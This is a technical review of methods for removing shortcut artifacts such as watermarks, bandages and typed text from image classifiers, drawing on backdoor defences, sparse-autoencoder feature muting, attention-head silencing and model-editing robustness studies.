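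Next, SODA finds the class that the trigger affects and alters images of that class until the network assigns them to the attacker's class. Finally, it adjusts only the weights connected to the responsible units, using 5% of the training data and the altered images with their correct labels. SODA's success suggests that the units responsible for a trigger can be identified even when the trigger is made from natural features. But the method is designed for one affected class and one target class, whereas a watermark can change predictions for every kind of object.

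Semantic backdoors are closer to natural artifacts than a white square is, but the attacker still gives the images containing them false labels and makes the backdoors almost perfect predictors. Both properties should help a defence, yet the older defences struggled. They would probably not do much better on a natural artifact that lacks these properties, although the false labels might also cause difficulties that a watermark would not.

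### When a trigger is just another feature

Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, argue that nothing inherent separates a planted backdoor trigger from a feature that occurs naturally in the data. They pasted hats onto ImageNet photographs of cats and kept the labels. Adding a hat to other test images then pushed predictions towards "cat". The training images were fairly plausible, and a dataset in which many cats really wore hats would contain the same pattern. They also point out that unaltered ImageNet has triggers, since adding a tennis ball to a picture can make a network predict "tennis ball".

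Therefore, no method can detect backdoors in general without assuming something about the trigger or the ordinary data. Some defences assume that marked images form a separate group inside the network, others that the trigger is small, and others that marked images do not help the network classify clean ones. An attacker can get around each defence by violating its assumption.

This supports the analogy because, if triggers are features, the methods for removing them should apply to features in general. It also weakens the analogy, because a method that removes features automatically might also remove one that the network needs. People can separate the Chinese characters from the flaps of a box because they know which of them belongs to a carton. When someone has already found the artifact, this knowledge supplies the missing assumption, so the argument is a much smaller obstacle to targeted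 repairs than to automatic ones.

Khaddaj and colleagues propose an assumption of their own, that the trigger is the strongest feature in the training data. Let $g(k)$ be the network's average output for the correct label on images with a feature when $k$ training images contain that feature. The feature's strength is

$$s(k) = g(k+1) - g(k),$$

the benefit of one more example. They estimated strength by training 100,000 networks on random parts of CIFAR-10, removed the training images that seemed to share the strongest feature, and trained again. In all eight attacks they tried, accuracy on images with the trigger recovered to between 83% and 85%, close to accuracy on clean images.

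Two of those attacks resemble a natural watermark especially closely, because the attacker only added a mark to images of one class. Even this simple marking lowered accuracy from about 87% to 72% in one attack and 52% in the other. The repair is a form of data cleaning, and the definition of strength can make common artifacts hard to detect. Once a network has seen enough examples to learn a cue fully, one more makes no difference, so the cue's strength is close to zero. This happened in one of the eight attacks, and the researchers had to use smaller random subsets of the data to detect the trigger. A watermark on hundreds of cartons could be hard to detect for the same reason.

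### Direct tests on networks that nobody attacked

Few researchers have tried backdoor removal on natural shortcuts, and there seem to be no published tests from 2025 or 2026. The closest work is *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (Tao, Wang and colleagues, 2022), which searched 56 ordinary networks, most of them image classifiers, for patterns that work like triggers and found 315. One patch covering 0.9% of the picture made a standard VGG16 misclassify 94% of ImageNet's validation images as the same class.

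Tao and colleagues report that defences designed for planted backdoors are largely ineffective against these natural ones. Retraining the networks on the patterns the team had found removed the weaknesses and lowered accuracy by less than 2%. The failure of the existing defences is a reason not to rely on them unchanged, but they failed on patterns optimised to fool the network. Such a pattern may work by strongly exciting units that recognise the real object, leaving no separate detector to delete. The network is more likely to have a separate detector for a watermark that was in its training data.

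For real watermarks, the closest evidence still comes from Linhardt and colleagues, who shrank whatever the classifier did not need for clean images. Their method uses the same principle as Fine-Pruning, and it made carton classifiers more robust when the clean images contained no watermark. Nobody seems to have tried Fine-Pruning or Adversarial Neuron Pruning on the carton watermark, although suitable images exist. The repairs on CIFAR-10 used 50 clean images per class, and ImageNet's validation set also has 50 images per class.

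## Whether the artifact can be separated from useful features

Pruning a unit removes everything the unit does, and silencing a head removes everything it contributes to the class token. This is harmless only if the unit or head deals with the artifact and little else. The watermark unit that Dreyer and colleagues found in ResNet-50 served four classes, and the digit 3 was hard to change with a single-weight edit, probably because it shares its features with 8. Researchers disagree about how typical such cases are. Those who prune units or silence heads expect the artifact to be confined to particular units or heads. Others expect it to be spread over many units that also do useful work, so they divide the network's activity differently before removing anything.

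### Units that do several jobs

Some units are polysemantic, such as one in an older ImageNet network that responds to both cars and the heads of cats. Deleting it to stop a classifier from relying on cars would also remove some of the evidence the classifier uses to recognize cats.

A common explanation for this mixing is that networks need to represent more features than they have units. *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (Sharma, 2026) describes how a network may store each feature as a direction, meaning a pattern of activity across many units. Each unit then helps represent several features.

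Suppose a layer has two units, with activations $a_1$ and $a_2$, and the network has learned two features. The shape of a carton adds 1 to $a_1$ and 2 to $a_2$. A watermark adds 2 to $a_1$ and 1 to $a_2$. The score for "carton" is $a_1 + a_2$.

| Image | Activations | Original score | Unit 1 deleted | Unit 2 deleted | Watermark subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carton | (1, 2) | 3 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
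| Watermark only | (2, 1) | 3 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Carton with watermark | (3, 3) | 6 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Deleting either unit removes some of the evidence for the carton and leaves some of the watermark's effect. Deleting unit 1 is better, but a watermark alone then still scores half as much as a real carton.

The last column uses both units together. The combination $(2a_1 - a_2)/3$ is 1 when the watermark is present and 0 when it is absent, regardless of the carton. Subtracting this value times the pattern $(2, 1)$ from the activations removes the watermark exactly. Replacing the weights $(1, 1)$ with $(-1, 2)$ makes the same repair, and deep feature reweighting can find weights like these given enough balanced data.

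Separating the watermark cleanly requires knowing the other features as well as the watermark's direction. Someone who knew only the watermark's pattern, (2, 1), might remove everything that lies along it. This would lower the carton's score from 3 to 0.6, because the carton's pattern overlaps with the watermark's.

Separating the artifact also becomes harder as the number of features grows. If packing tape adds 1 to each unit, the weights $(-1, 2)$ cut its contribution from 2 to 1. No pair of weights can remove the watermark's contribution without changing that of the carton or the tape.

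### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder tries to recover the separate features from a layer's mixed activations. It is a small network with two steps. The encoder turns the activations $x$ into a longer list of feature activations $z$, and the decoder rebuilds $x$ from that list:

$$z = \max(0,\; W_{\text{enc}}x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}z + b_{\text{dec}} .$$

Training on $M$ images minimises

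$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\Big[\lVert x_i - \hat{x}_i\rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_j |z_{ij}|\Big].$$

The first term penalises errors in the rebuilt activations. The second penalises feature activity, which pushes the autoencoder to represent each image with only a few features. Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is one feature's direction. Sharma's autoencoder has 8,192 features for a layer with 768 channels.

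The penalty helps because most features are absent from most images. In the example, activations of (1, 1) can be read simply as tape, and (2, 1) as a watermark. But (3, 3) could be either a carton with a watermark or a large amount of tape. With every direction scaled to length one, the feature activity adds up to 4.47 for the carton with a watermark and 4.24 for the tape, so the penalty slightly favours tape even when the image shows a watermarked carton. Such coincidences are rarer in real layers, which have far more units, but a learned feature may still have more than one meaning. One of Sharma's features responded mostly to the rear landing gear of the Boeing 737 and sometimes to the area around its engines.

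To mute a feature, the developer sets its entry in $z$ to zero before the decoder runs, and the classifier continues from the altered activations. The classifier's weights don't change, so the cue's influence returns unless the autoencoder runs on every image. Replacing $x$ with $\hat{x}$ also introduces reconstruction errors, which can shift predictions even if no feature is muted. Sharma therefore measures the effect of reconstruction alone as a control.

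*SALVE* uses an autoencoder to make a permanent edit instead. If $c_j$ is the chosen feature's decoder entry for unit $j$, the method changes each last-layer weight to

$$w'_{ij} = w_{ij}\,\max(0,\; 1 - \alpha|c_j|),$$

where $\alpha$ sets the strength. This shrinks the weights of the units that the feature uses most, but it can never change a weight's sign. In the carton example, the pattern (2, 1) and $\alpha = 0.5$ give weights of $(0, 0.5)$. A carton then scores 1 and a bare watermark 0.5, the same two-to-one ratio as after deleting unit 1, and no other value of $\alpha$ improves on it. The edit is permanent, but it gives up the advantage of working with directions.

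A *SALVE* experiment also shows that a feature with a clear meaning can still be useful for other classes. In a ResNet-18, a feature for towers responded to both churches and old, column-shaped petrol pumps. Suppressing it barely affected accuracy on churches, which the network could recognise by other features, but lowered accuracy on petrol pumps. Accuracy on chain saws rose slightly, apparently because the network had treated towers as evidence against them. Even when an artifact's feature can be separated from the others, removing it may therefore harm classes that legitimately depend on it, as with a feature for written text in CLIP.

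### Muting one per cent of the features

The strongest result for autoencoders on an artifact comes from a paper presented in April 2026. Ahsan, Tawadros and colleagues, in *Weakly Supervised Shortcut Learning Mitigation Using Sparse Autoencoders*, trained autoencoders on the last hidden layer of two networks, ResNet50 and the older AlexNet. Their method then needs a small set of images labelled by class and by whether the cue is present:

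1. Run the labelled images through the network and the encoder, and record how strongly each feature activates on each image.
2. Calculate the correlation between each feature's activations and the presence of the cue (1 if present, 0 if absent).
3. Mute the 1% of features with the highest correlations.
4. Decode what remains and pass it to the unchanged last layer.

The labelled set has equal numbers from all four groups, so the cue is unrelated to the class within it. If the method used the training data instead, it would also mute a feature for benign lesions, because that feature correlates with the cue there.

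In the skin-lesion photographs, the cue is again the coloured patch, which is a bandage. Half of the benign lesions have one, compared with 0.5% of the malignant ones, and accuracy is lowest on malignant lesions with a bandage. The other test is Waterbirds. The table gives worst-group accuracy in per cent with 25 and 200 labelled images per group. Subsampling means training on equal numbers of images from every group.

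| Data and network | Original | Muting (25 / 200) | Deep feature reweighting (25 / 200) | Subsampling (25 / 200) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skin lesions, ResNet50 | 33.5 | 74.9 / 74.8 | 20.6 / 73.0 | 27.7 / 58.1 |
| Skin lesions, AlexNet | 38.6 | 52.8 / 58.9 | 47.0 / 66.1 | 45.2 / 66.5 |
| Waterbirds, ResNet50 | 67.9 | 83.3 / 83.6 | 78.4 / 83.4 | 59.0 / 76.2 |
| Waterbirds, AlexNet | 20.2 | 41.2 / 50.3 | 58.4 / 57.0 | 53.1 / 72.1 |

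In the first row, with 25 labels per group, muting more than doubled worst-group accuracy and raised average accuracy across the groups from 71.6% to 83.0%. Deep feature reweighting lowered worst-group accuracy. It has to fit about 2,000 weights for each class to 100 images, whereas muting uses the labels only to rank features that the autoencoder has already learned without them. With 200 labels per group, muting's advantage shrinks to 1.8 points, or about two of the 100 images in each test group.

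Muting also worked with labels from a single class. It reached 74.3% using 25 benign lesions with bandages and 25 without. This is useful because malignant lesions with bandages are the images a hospital is least likely to have. A developer whose classifier relies on a watermark could similarly use only images of cartons, with and without the watermark.

In AlexNet, by contrast, muting fell behind both alternatives on the skin lesions once they had 100 or more labels per group. On Waterbirds, subsampling and deep feature reweighting were both ahead of muting at every number of labels. Extra labels helped muting much less than they helped subsampling, so a poor ranking is probably not the main problem. It seems more likely that the autoencoder did not cleanly separate the background from the birds in this network. Ahsan and colleagues link the steady ResNet50 results on skin lesions to features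 that clearly encode the bandages.

Ahsan and colleagues expect that muting the network's own units would be catastrophic for accuracy, but they do not include it as a baseline. In the nearest comparable experiment, by Le, Schlötterer and Seifert, deleting a ResNet-18's obvious patch detectors barely helped the worst-performing group. The networks and test images differ, but the two results suggest that the representation of the bandage is spread over units that no simple threshold picks out, while an autoencoder can gather much of it into a few features.

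### What the plateau implies

For ResNet50 on Waterbirds, Ahsan and colleagues also muted increasing shares of the features, starting with those with the highest correlations. Accuracy rose sharply at first, so the muting itself made a difference, not just the reconstruction. Accuracy then stayed level until they had muted more than 70% of the features. They take this as a sign of a stable separation between the cue and the useful features, and note that the percentage doesn't need tuning on a validation set.

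The plateau is weak evidence that muting is precise. If muting 1% and muting 70% give the same accuracy, we cannot tell from accuracy on this task whether the method also muted useful features. Suppose 30 features carry information about the birds and are scattered through the ranking. Muting 70% would remove about 21 of them, and accuracy could stay level only if the other nine were enough. Alternatively, the useful features could all lie near the bottom of the ranking. That would be a real separation, but it would be surprising, because features for birds should have correlations near zero with a balanced background and so lie somewhere in the middle. Redundancy seems more likely, perhaps along with many features that rarely activate.

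Features are more likely to be redundant in this task because it has only two classes, and the last layer needs only one number to separate landbirds from waterbirds. A classifier with 1,000 classes draws on far more of its features, so a loss of features that has no visible effect on Waterbirds could ruin its accuracy on several classes. The paper neither mutes the same number of features at random nor tests the muted network on a second task, though either would help to show whether the artifact can be separated from useful features.

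The ranking also works better for artifacts than for backgrounds, because the method mutes only features that become more active when the cue is present. A bandage is either there or not, so this should catch most of its effect. On Waterbirds, if the labels mark water as the cue, features for land have the lowest correlations and the method mutes them last, so the network could keep using land as evidence for landbirds.

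### Muting text features in CLIP

Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025), in *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders*, used the same approach against typographic attacks. They trained an autoencoder with 49,152 features on the last layer of a small CLIP model, then compared each feature's average activation on ImageNet-100 images with and without a typed word. They selected the features that were much more active on the images with words and added others with similar directions, for a total of 495 features, again about 1%. Muting them lowered ImageNet accuracy by 0.7 points. The table shows percentage accuracy on photographs with misleading words.

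| Defence | RTA-100 | PAINT | Disentangling |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66 | 63 | 54 |
| Learned prefix | 73 | 66 | 83 |
| Muted features | 72 | 67 | 79 |
| Both | 73 | 67 | 88 |

The two defences are easy to combine because the learned prefix changes only the captions. Muting features alone raised accuracy by between 4 and 25 points. In a CLIP model of similar size, *Dyslexify* silenced heads instead and gained about six points more than muting did on both RTA-100 and Disentangling. The comparison is rough because the unedited models started from different accuracies, but it provides no evidence that the finer division into features makes a better defence against text.

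For broader cues, features had an advantage over units. Joseph and colleagues selected features and units by the same rule and deleted them one layer at a time. In CelebA, where the task this time was to classify gender and the cue was blond hair, deleting features raised worst-group accuracy from 77.8% to 81.1%, while deleting units raised it to at most 78.9%. The percentages fit a group of 180 images, so the gains are six images for features and two for units. On Waterbirds, deleting features raised worst-group accuracy from 22.4% to 24.6%, and deleting units changed nothing. They also report the best of several autoencoders for each layer, which somewhat inflates the results for features.

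These gains are small because the rule did not allow overall accuracy to fall. When the researchers let accuracy in the other groups fall by up to 4%, the worst group reached 86.7% on CelebA and 36.6% on Waterbirds. How much accuracy the repair sacrifices is therefore partly a choice, and the researchers would not face that choice if the features were cleanly separate.

The best layer for muting depended on the cue. Under the strict rule, muting worked best near the start of the network for backgrounds and in the later half for blond hair. Joseph and colleagues suggest that diffuse cues are easier to isolate early, before they mix with other features, and that localised cues are easier to isolate later. If they are right, a watermark in one corner might need muting at a different layer from a colour cast over the whole image.

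### Whether two autoencoders find the same feature

Autoencoders trained on the same activations learn different features when they start from different random weights. A developer who finds a "watermark feature" might therefore have found a property of the classifier or a product of one autoencoder's training run.

Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, tested this in November 2026 on two image encoders, DINOv2 and SigLIP. Li trained five autoencoders on the same layer, each from a different random seed, and paired every feature in one with the feature in another whose direction was most similar, allowing each feature only one partner. Li then subtracted the first feature from the layer's activations and recorded the change $\delta$ in the encoder's output. Subtracting the partner instead gave a change $\delta'$. The pair passes if

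$$\frac{\sum\lVert \delta' - \delta\rVert^2}{\sum\lVert \delta\rVert^2} \le 0.25 ,$$

with both sums running over the same test images. A partner whose removal has the right effect at exactly half the strength just passes.

| Encoder and layer | Features | Pairs that pass | Features that pass with all four other autoencoders |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, layer 6 of 12 | 6,144 | 12% | 8% |
| SigLIP, layer 11 of 12 | 6,144 | 41% | 33% |
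| DINOv2, layer 11 of 12 | 3,072 | 70% | 58% |

Chance does not explain the passes, since no pair passed when Li shuffled the partners or replaced the second autoencoder with one whose directions stayed random. But even in the best setting, three pairs in ten failed. The size of the autoencoder seems to matter a good deal. The pass rate was 41% for an autoencoder with 6,144 features on layer 11 of DINOv2, which Li used to develop the test, and 70% for one half as large.

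Two features with similar directions can have different effects, because they can add the same pattern to different parts of an image. In layer 6, 208 of the 512 pairs that matched closely in both direction and encoder weights still failed. Replacing the first feature with a weighted mixture of the second autoencoder's features hardly helped, so the failures are not simply cases of one feature splitting into several. Comparing what the two features add to the edited layer takes little compute, since it doesn't require running the rest of the encoder, and it predicted the outcome correctly for about 99% of pairs.

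Li sampled features at random and did not look at artifacts, so the result is more a reason for caution about naming individual features than an objection to repairs, which only need the muted features to carry the cue as a group. Ahsan and colleagues repeated their experiments, including autoencoder training, with three seeds. With labels from all four groups, the standard deviation of worst-group accuracy after muting was about one point or less. Two autoencoders may divide the bandage into different features and still allow equally good repairs.

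### Separating the mark from the image

In *Revisiting Explainable AI through Model-Independent Concept Dictionaries* (October 2026), Schnake, Schöppenthau and colleagues avoid mixed units by working on pixels. They express each image as a sum of a few elements from a learned dictionary, such as short pen strokes. In one experiment, they added a watermark (a horizontal stripe, a dotted line or a small signature) to every training image of the handwritten digit 6. They ranked the dictionary elements by how much the parts relevant to the network's prediction overlapped with the watermark, subtracted the highest-ranked elements from the training images, and trained a new network on the result. The test images had watermarks spread evenly over all ten digits.

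Accuracy peaked after they removed 2.8% of the elements for the stripe, 5.8% for the dotted line and 1.0% for the signature. At those peaks, it came within 0.7, 0.0 and 0.2 points, respectively, of a network trained on images that never had a watermark. When they used Fourier waves or wavelets instead of the learned strokes, removing elements distorted the whole digit, and for the stripe and the dotted line the new network did no better than the original.

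This shows that a watermark can largely be separated from the object in the image, at least when both consist of simple strokes on a plain background, but not that a trained network represents them separately. The method also cleans the data and retrains the network rather than editing it, and Schnake and colleagues gave it the watermark's exact position. They argue that changing the data is safer because a network repaired internally could relearn the shortcut the next time someone updates it.

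### A weaker benchmark than it looks

Much of the evidence on separation comes from Waterbirds, which may be less useful for testing newer encoders. Dhimoila, Picard and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Framework for Concept-Based Representational Similarity*, planned to use it to measure how well autoencoder features isolate a misleading background. They dropped the test because DINOv2, SigLIP and a standard vision transformer "do not seem to catch the spurious correlation", though they give no figures or explanation. If a classifier built on such an encoder barely uses the background, a repair has little to remove, and differences between methods are mostly noise.

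The problem does not affect every network. AlexNet's worst-group accuracy was 20.2% before any repair. The CLIP model that Joseph and colleagues used scored 22.4%, but its accuracy over all images was only 68.8%, so some of its errors may have nothing to do with backgrounds. A large gain on AlexNet may therefore be weak evidence about the encoders that developers now use. The skin-lesion photographs are the better test, since the bandage is a real artifact and ResNet50 clearly relied on it.

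### When a whole unit or head is good enough

Researchers who edit units or heads can accept that most units are mixed but still argue that some artifacts are concentrated enough to edit this way. In CLIP's ResNet-50, a single early filter accounted for almost three quarters of the accuracy lost to a text logo. In CLIP's transformers, Liu and colleagues found some late heads whose features were overwhelmingly about text and others whose features were overwhelmingly about objects, though they did not classify the heads in between. In such cases, an autoencoder adds a second network to train and run without an obvious benefit.

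The reply is much weaker for cues that a network has learned in many places. Deleting the text units that MILAN had found in a ResNet-18 recovered less than half of the lost accuracy, even when deletion stopped at the most favourable point. Tsoy and Konstantinov (2025), in *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks*, studied how widely a shortcut is spread across a network's layers. They blended a handwritten digit into the corner of CIFAR-10 photographs so that the digit predicted the class, and divided each network into six blocks of layers. They trained two copies side by side, one on images with informative digits and the other on images with random digits, and the copies shared some of their blocks. By changing which blocks the copies shared, they estimated how much each block contributed to the extra errors on images with a random digit.

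In the four types of network tested, no block accounted for all of the damage, and none accounted for far more than the rest. This result concerns layers rather than individual units, so information about a watermark could still reach the prediction through a bottleneck of a few filters, even if every later block had adapted to it during training.

Early blocks mostly learned to represent the watermark, while later blocks mostly lost information about the object. This is a serious problem for any repair by removal, because muting or pruning can fix only the first kind of damage. If the classifier is still weak after the cue is gone, the developer would have to retrain the later blocks.

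## Whether the repair survives a change in the data

Developers usually check a repair on images much like the ones they used to make it. Later, the photographs may be blurrier, the watermark may look different, a new artifact may appear, or someone may train the classifier further. An edit can keep working after one of these changes and fail after another, and researchers have tested some of these changes far more than others.

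### Blurred images, drawings and hard photographs

Brown and colleagues tested whether edits make a classifier less robust, meaning less accurate on images unlike its training data. They edited VGG16 and a vision transformer, both trained on ImageNet, and a large version of CLIP, then tested them on three variants of ImageNet. ImageNet-C adds corruptions such as blur and bad weather, ImageNet-R has paintings and drawings of ImageNet classes, and ImageNet-A has natural photographs that several ResNet-50 networks had misclassified. The results they discuss come mostly from ImageNet-C and ImageNet-R.

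None of their edits removed overlaid text or a watermark, so applying the results to artifacts is an inference. The edits to the ImageNet classifiers reused Santurkar and colleagues' tasks, which involved vehicles on snow and new textures. The edits to CLIP improved its accuracy on handwritten digits, house numbers and distance estimation. The inference is more reasonable for the snow and texture edits because they map an altered image to the internal pattern of the original, as an artifact repair does, whereas the CLIP edits taught the model something new.

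Brown and colleagues measure two penalties. Let $D_{\text{orig}}$ be the ordinary test images and $D_{\text{edit}}$ the images that the edit should fix, with a tilde marking the degraded or stylised version of each set. Then

$$P_{\text{orig}} = \text{Acc}(f_{\text{edited}}, \tilde D_{\text{orig}}) - \text{Acc}(f_{\text{original}}, \tilde D_{\text{orig}}),$$

$$P_{\text{edit}} = \text{Acc}(f_{\text{edited}}, \tilde D_{\text{edit}}) - \text{Acc}(f_{\text{edited}}, D_{\text{edit}}).$$

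A negative value means a loss of accuracy. The invented figures below are for an edit that helps a classifier recognise vehicles on snow.

| Test images | Before the edit | After the edit |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 72% | 71% |
| ImageNet, blurred | 45% | 42% |
| Vehicles on snow | 50% | 70% |
| Vehicles on snow, blurred | 35% | 48% |

Here $P_{\text{orig}} = 42 - 45 = -3$ points and $P_{\text{edit}} = 48 - 70 = -22$ points. Despite the large drop in $P_{\text{edit}}$, the edit raised accuracy on the blurred vehicles by 13 points. The original network also lost 15 points to blur, so the edit accounts for only 7 of the 22. $P_{\text{orig}}$ is better evidence of harm because it compares the two networks on the same images, although one of its three points is also lost on clear images.

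Both penalties were negative for every editing method that Brown and colleagues tried, but the size of the loss varied. In VGG16, rewriting lost less accuracy on corrupted ImageNet images than fine-tuning a single layer did, at every strength of corruption. Both methods targeted the same internal pattern, but fine-tuning could change the layer in any direction, so rewriting probably lost less because its changes were restricted. Brown and colleagues also conclude that rewriting lost less than fine-tuning the whole network.

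In both VGG16 and the vision transformer, rewriting also had a smaller penalty on the edited task than two methods that changed many layers. Low rank alone was not enough to keep this penalty small, since a simpler low-rank edit that found its direction by gradient descent instead of using the matrix $C$ did poorly on it.

Two technical problems make the exact size of these losses uncertain. First, the images for the texture edits came from the ImageNet validation set, and ImageNet-C consists of corrupted copies of that set. This overlap would tend to make the edited networks look better, but it was small, averaging 0.2% of the validation images and never much above 1%. Second, the code subtracted the average key before computing $C$, which may have made rewriting look worse than it is. In the earlier example with two channels, the ordinary keys were $(1, 0)$ and $(1, 1)$. Subtracting their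 average leaves zero in the first channel for both, so the edit would treat that channel as free to change, even though every image uses it. Brown and colleagues suspect that the effect was small because nearby normalisation layers limit how large the average can be.

Editing different layers could give similar accuracy on the edited task but different robustness. In CLIP, fine-tuning an early layer worked better than fine-tuning a late one on house numbers, while fine-tuning a late layer worked well for estimating distances. Yang and colleagues tried editing groups of three neighbouring layers in a vision transformer, using volleyballs that the network had mistaken for basketballs. Changing attention layers did more harm to unrelated predictions than changing feed-forward layers. Tsoy and Konstantinov advise choosing layers separately for each dataset and type of network. A layer that suits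 the carton watermark in ResNet-50 may therefore be a poor choice for a skin-lesion classifier.

There is less evidence on pruning. *When Does Pruning Benefit Vision Representations?* (2025) tested pruned networks on 17 sets of distorted images and found that smaller models were generally more stable than larger ones. But those networks were pruned for compression, which can remove more than 95% of a network's weights without regard to what they detect. Deleting a dozen filters that detect text is a much smaller change, and nobody seems to have measured how it affects a classifier's performance on blurred images or drawings.

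If the data changes, an edit that applies only to certain images might also miss some that need it. One version of the method in *Exploring and Leveraging Class Vectors for Classifier Editing* shifts an image's final activations only if they are similar enough to the average for a chosen class. The conditional silencing of CLIP's heads also uses a threshold. Blur, for example, could push an image to the wrong side of either threshold. A permanent change to the weights avoids this particular failure.

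### Moving part of the way back

If an edit costs too much robustness, a developer can mix the edited weights $W'$ with the original weights $W$:

$$W(\alpha) = (1-\alpha)W + \alpha W'.$$

At $\alpha = 0$ the mixed network is the original, and at $\alpha = 1$ it is the fully edited one. Other researchers had mixed weights after fine-tuning whole models, and Brown and colleagues found that this also works when the edit changes only one layer. In VGG16, ImageNet accuracy generally fell as accuracy on snowy vehicles rose, but the trade-off curve was roughly concave, so a partial edit kept a larger share of the benefit than of the loss. For instance, if the full edit gained 20 points on snow and lost 4 on ImageNet, a partial edit might gain 14 and lose only 1.

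Their own method, single-layer interpolation, fine-tunes one layer and then mixes its new weights with the original ones. They compared it with mixing a fully fine-tuned CLIP model in the same way. With either method, moving back towards the original weights generally restored accuracy on corrupted images. On all three tasks, the single-layer version kept more of this accuracy for some layers. This held at every mixture they measured for distance estimation, but only near the fully edited weights for handwritten digits and house numbers.

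On digits and house numbers, mixing the whole model gave a better balance between accuracy on the new task and on ordinary ImageNet images than mixing a single layer. For some layers, the single-layer method did worse than the whole-model one on corrupted images and drawings. Changing fewer weights therefore does not guarantee a more robust network.

Moving the repaired weights back towards the original weights also restores part of the artifact's influence, a drawback that does not appear in these tasks. A rank-one rewrite adds $\Lambda(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}$ to the weights, and mixing multiplies this update by $\alpha$. In a linear layer, the output for the artifact then moves only a fraction $\alpha$ of the way towards the output for a blank surface.

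Suppose a watermark adds 6 to the score for "carton" on a photograph of a crate, and without it "crate" would lead by 4. If the class scores change in proportion to the mix, mixing at $\alpha = 0.5$ leaves 3 of the 6 points, and the network still predicts "crate". Now suppose that blur reduces the crate's lead to 2. The remaining 3 points then make the network predict "carton", an error the full edit would have prevented. Mixing can therefore make the repair less robust even when it makes the network more robust on ordinary images. A developer choosing $\alpha$ would need to test degraded images both with and without the watermark.

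### A different version of the artifact

Rewriting worked on textures that were not used in the edit, and silencing attention heads chosen using typed words also helped against sticky notes. But how well a repair carries over depends on how similarly the network represents the old and new versions of the artifact, which may not match how similar they look to a person.

This is easiest to see for a repair that removes one direction from the final activations. Zaigrajew and colleagues replace the activations $h$ with

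$$\bar h = h - (v^{\top}h)\,v,$$

where $v$ is a vector of length one pointing in the artifact's direction. Suppose a new watermark adds a vector $u$, also of length one, whose cosine similarity to $v$ is $s$. After the repair, a vector of length $\sqrt{1-s^2}$ remains. With $s = 0.9$, that is 44% of the original length, so even a close match leaves a good deal behind. What remains affects the prediction only if the last layer uses it.

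ImageNet-W, the watermarked test set from *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, would be a good way to measure whether a repair for the carton watermark survives a change in the data. A developer could make the repair using the factory names in the training images, then test it on the different characters in ImageNet-W. No one seems to have published such a test for rewriting or pruning.

### Another artifact in the same images

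Removing one cue can expose the network's reliance on another, which Li and colleagues compare to Whac-A-Mole. To study this, they built the UrbanCars dataset by pasting cars onto backgrounds and adding a second object beside each car. The classifier has to separate urban cars, such as sedans, from country cars, such as trucks. In training, the background and the object each match the type of car 95% of the time, so neither matches in only 0.25% of the images.

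They did not test rewriting or pruning. On UrbanCars, deep feature reweighting retrained only the last layer, while the other methods trained the whole network. The table shows how far accuracy falls, in percentage points, from the training mix to images where a cue is misleading.

| Repair | Cues labelled | Background misleads | Object misleads | Both mislead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 15.3 | 11.2 | 69.2 |
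| Deep feature reweighting | Background | 9.8 | 13.6 | 58.9 |
| Deep feature reweighting | Object | 19.1 | 8.6 | 64.9 |
| Deep feature reweighting | Both | 10.7 | 6.9 | 45.2 |

Retraining the layer against one cue increased the loss from the other by a few points. Training the whole network on equal numbers from each group had a far larger side effect. When the groups were defined only by the object, the loss from a misleading background rose to 60.2 points. Keeping the earlier layers fixed seems to have limited this side effect, but it also left most of the loss in place when both cues were misleading.

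On ImageNet, every mitigation method in the main comparison trained only the last layer of a ResNet-50. Several methods altered the training images to make a particular cue less useful. The first column of figures shows clean accuracy, and the others show changes in percentage points.

| Images used to retrain the layer | Clean accuracy | Loss when watermark added | Gain on cartons when watermark added | Loss when background changed |
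|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 76.4% | 25.4 | 30 | 5.2 |
| Watermarks added at random | 76.3% | 5.8 | 14 | 5.3 |
| New textures | 75.9% | 25.9 | 36 | 5.7 |
| New backgrounds | 76.0% | 25.0 | 36 | 4.7 |
| All of these, separate last layers | 76.3% | 6.2 | 10 | 3.8 |

Adding watermarks at random removed more than three quarters of the overall drop in accuracy from the watermark and barely reduced clean accuracy. It made the network only about 0.15 points more sensitive to backgrounds. In the other direction, training on new textures or backgrounds raised the watermark's boost to carton accuracy from 30 points to 36, but this is a difference of only three images, because the validation set has 50 carton images. The evidence for a Whac-A-Mole effect is therefore much stronger for UrbanCars than for the real watermark.

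The last row is Li and colleagues' own method, Last Layer Ensemble. It trains a separate last layer for each type of image alteration, because an alteration that helps against one cue can make another more prominent. For example, giving a picture a new texture can make its watermark stand out. Another small classifier estimates which type of alteration is present in a test image, and its estimates set the weight of each layer's scores. The method reduced reliance on all the cues they tested, but the watermark still added 10 points to accuracy on cartons.

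*Peel, Don't Whack* explains how removing a cue can make some predictions worse even if the network does not come to rely more on anything else. In its simplified linear model, each cue has a strength $s_j$ and the object has a strength $s_c$. For a group of images, the margin in favour of the correct class is

$$M = s_c + \sum_{\text{helpful cues}} s_j - \sum_{\text{misleading cues}} s_j ,$$

and the prediction is correct if $M$ is positive. The sums cover only cues that the repair has not removed. Suppose the object has a strength of 1, a watermark 1.5 and the background 2.

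| Watermark | Background | Original margin | Margin with watermark's influence removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helps | Helps | 4.5 | 3 |
| Misleads | Helps | 1.5 | 3 |
| Helps | Misleads | 0.5 | −1 |
| Misleads | Misleads | −2.5 | −1 |

In the third row, the watermark had been offsetting a misleading background. Removing the watermark's influence makes the prediction wrong, although the background is no stronger than before. This happens whenever the original margin is positive but no larger than the strength of the removed cue. The worst margin still improves, from −2.5 to −1. All groups become correct once the object outweighs the remaining cues combined, so a developer may not have to remove every artifact.

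The theory describes training on altered images, but the same arithmetic applies to deleting a cue's contribution from the last layer. Deletion leaves the layer's other weights unchanged, so it can remove support that the cue happened to provide without strengthening another cue. Retraining can both remove that support and strengthen another cue, so a larger loss from a misleading background in UrbanCars does not by itself prove that the retrained network relies more on the background.

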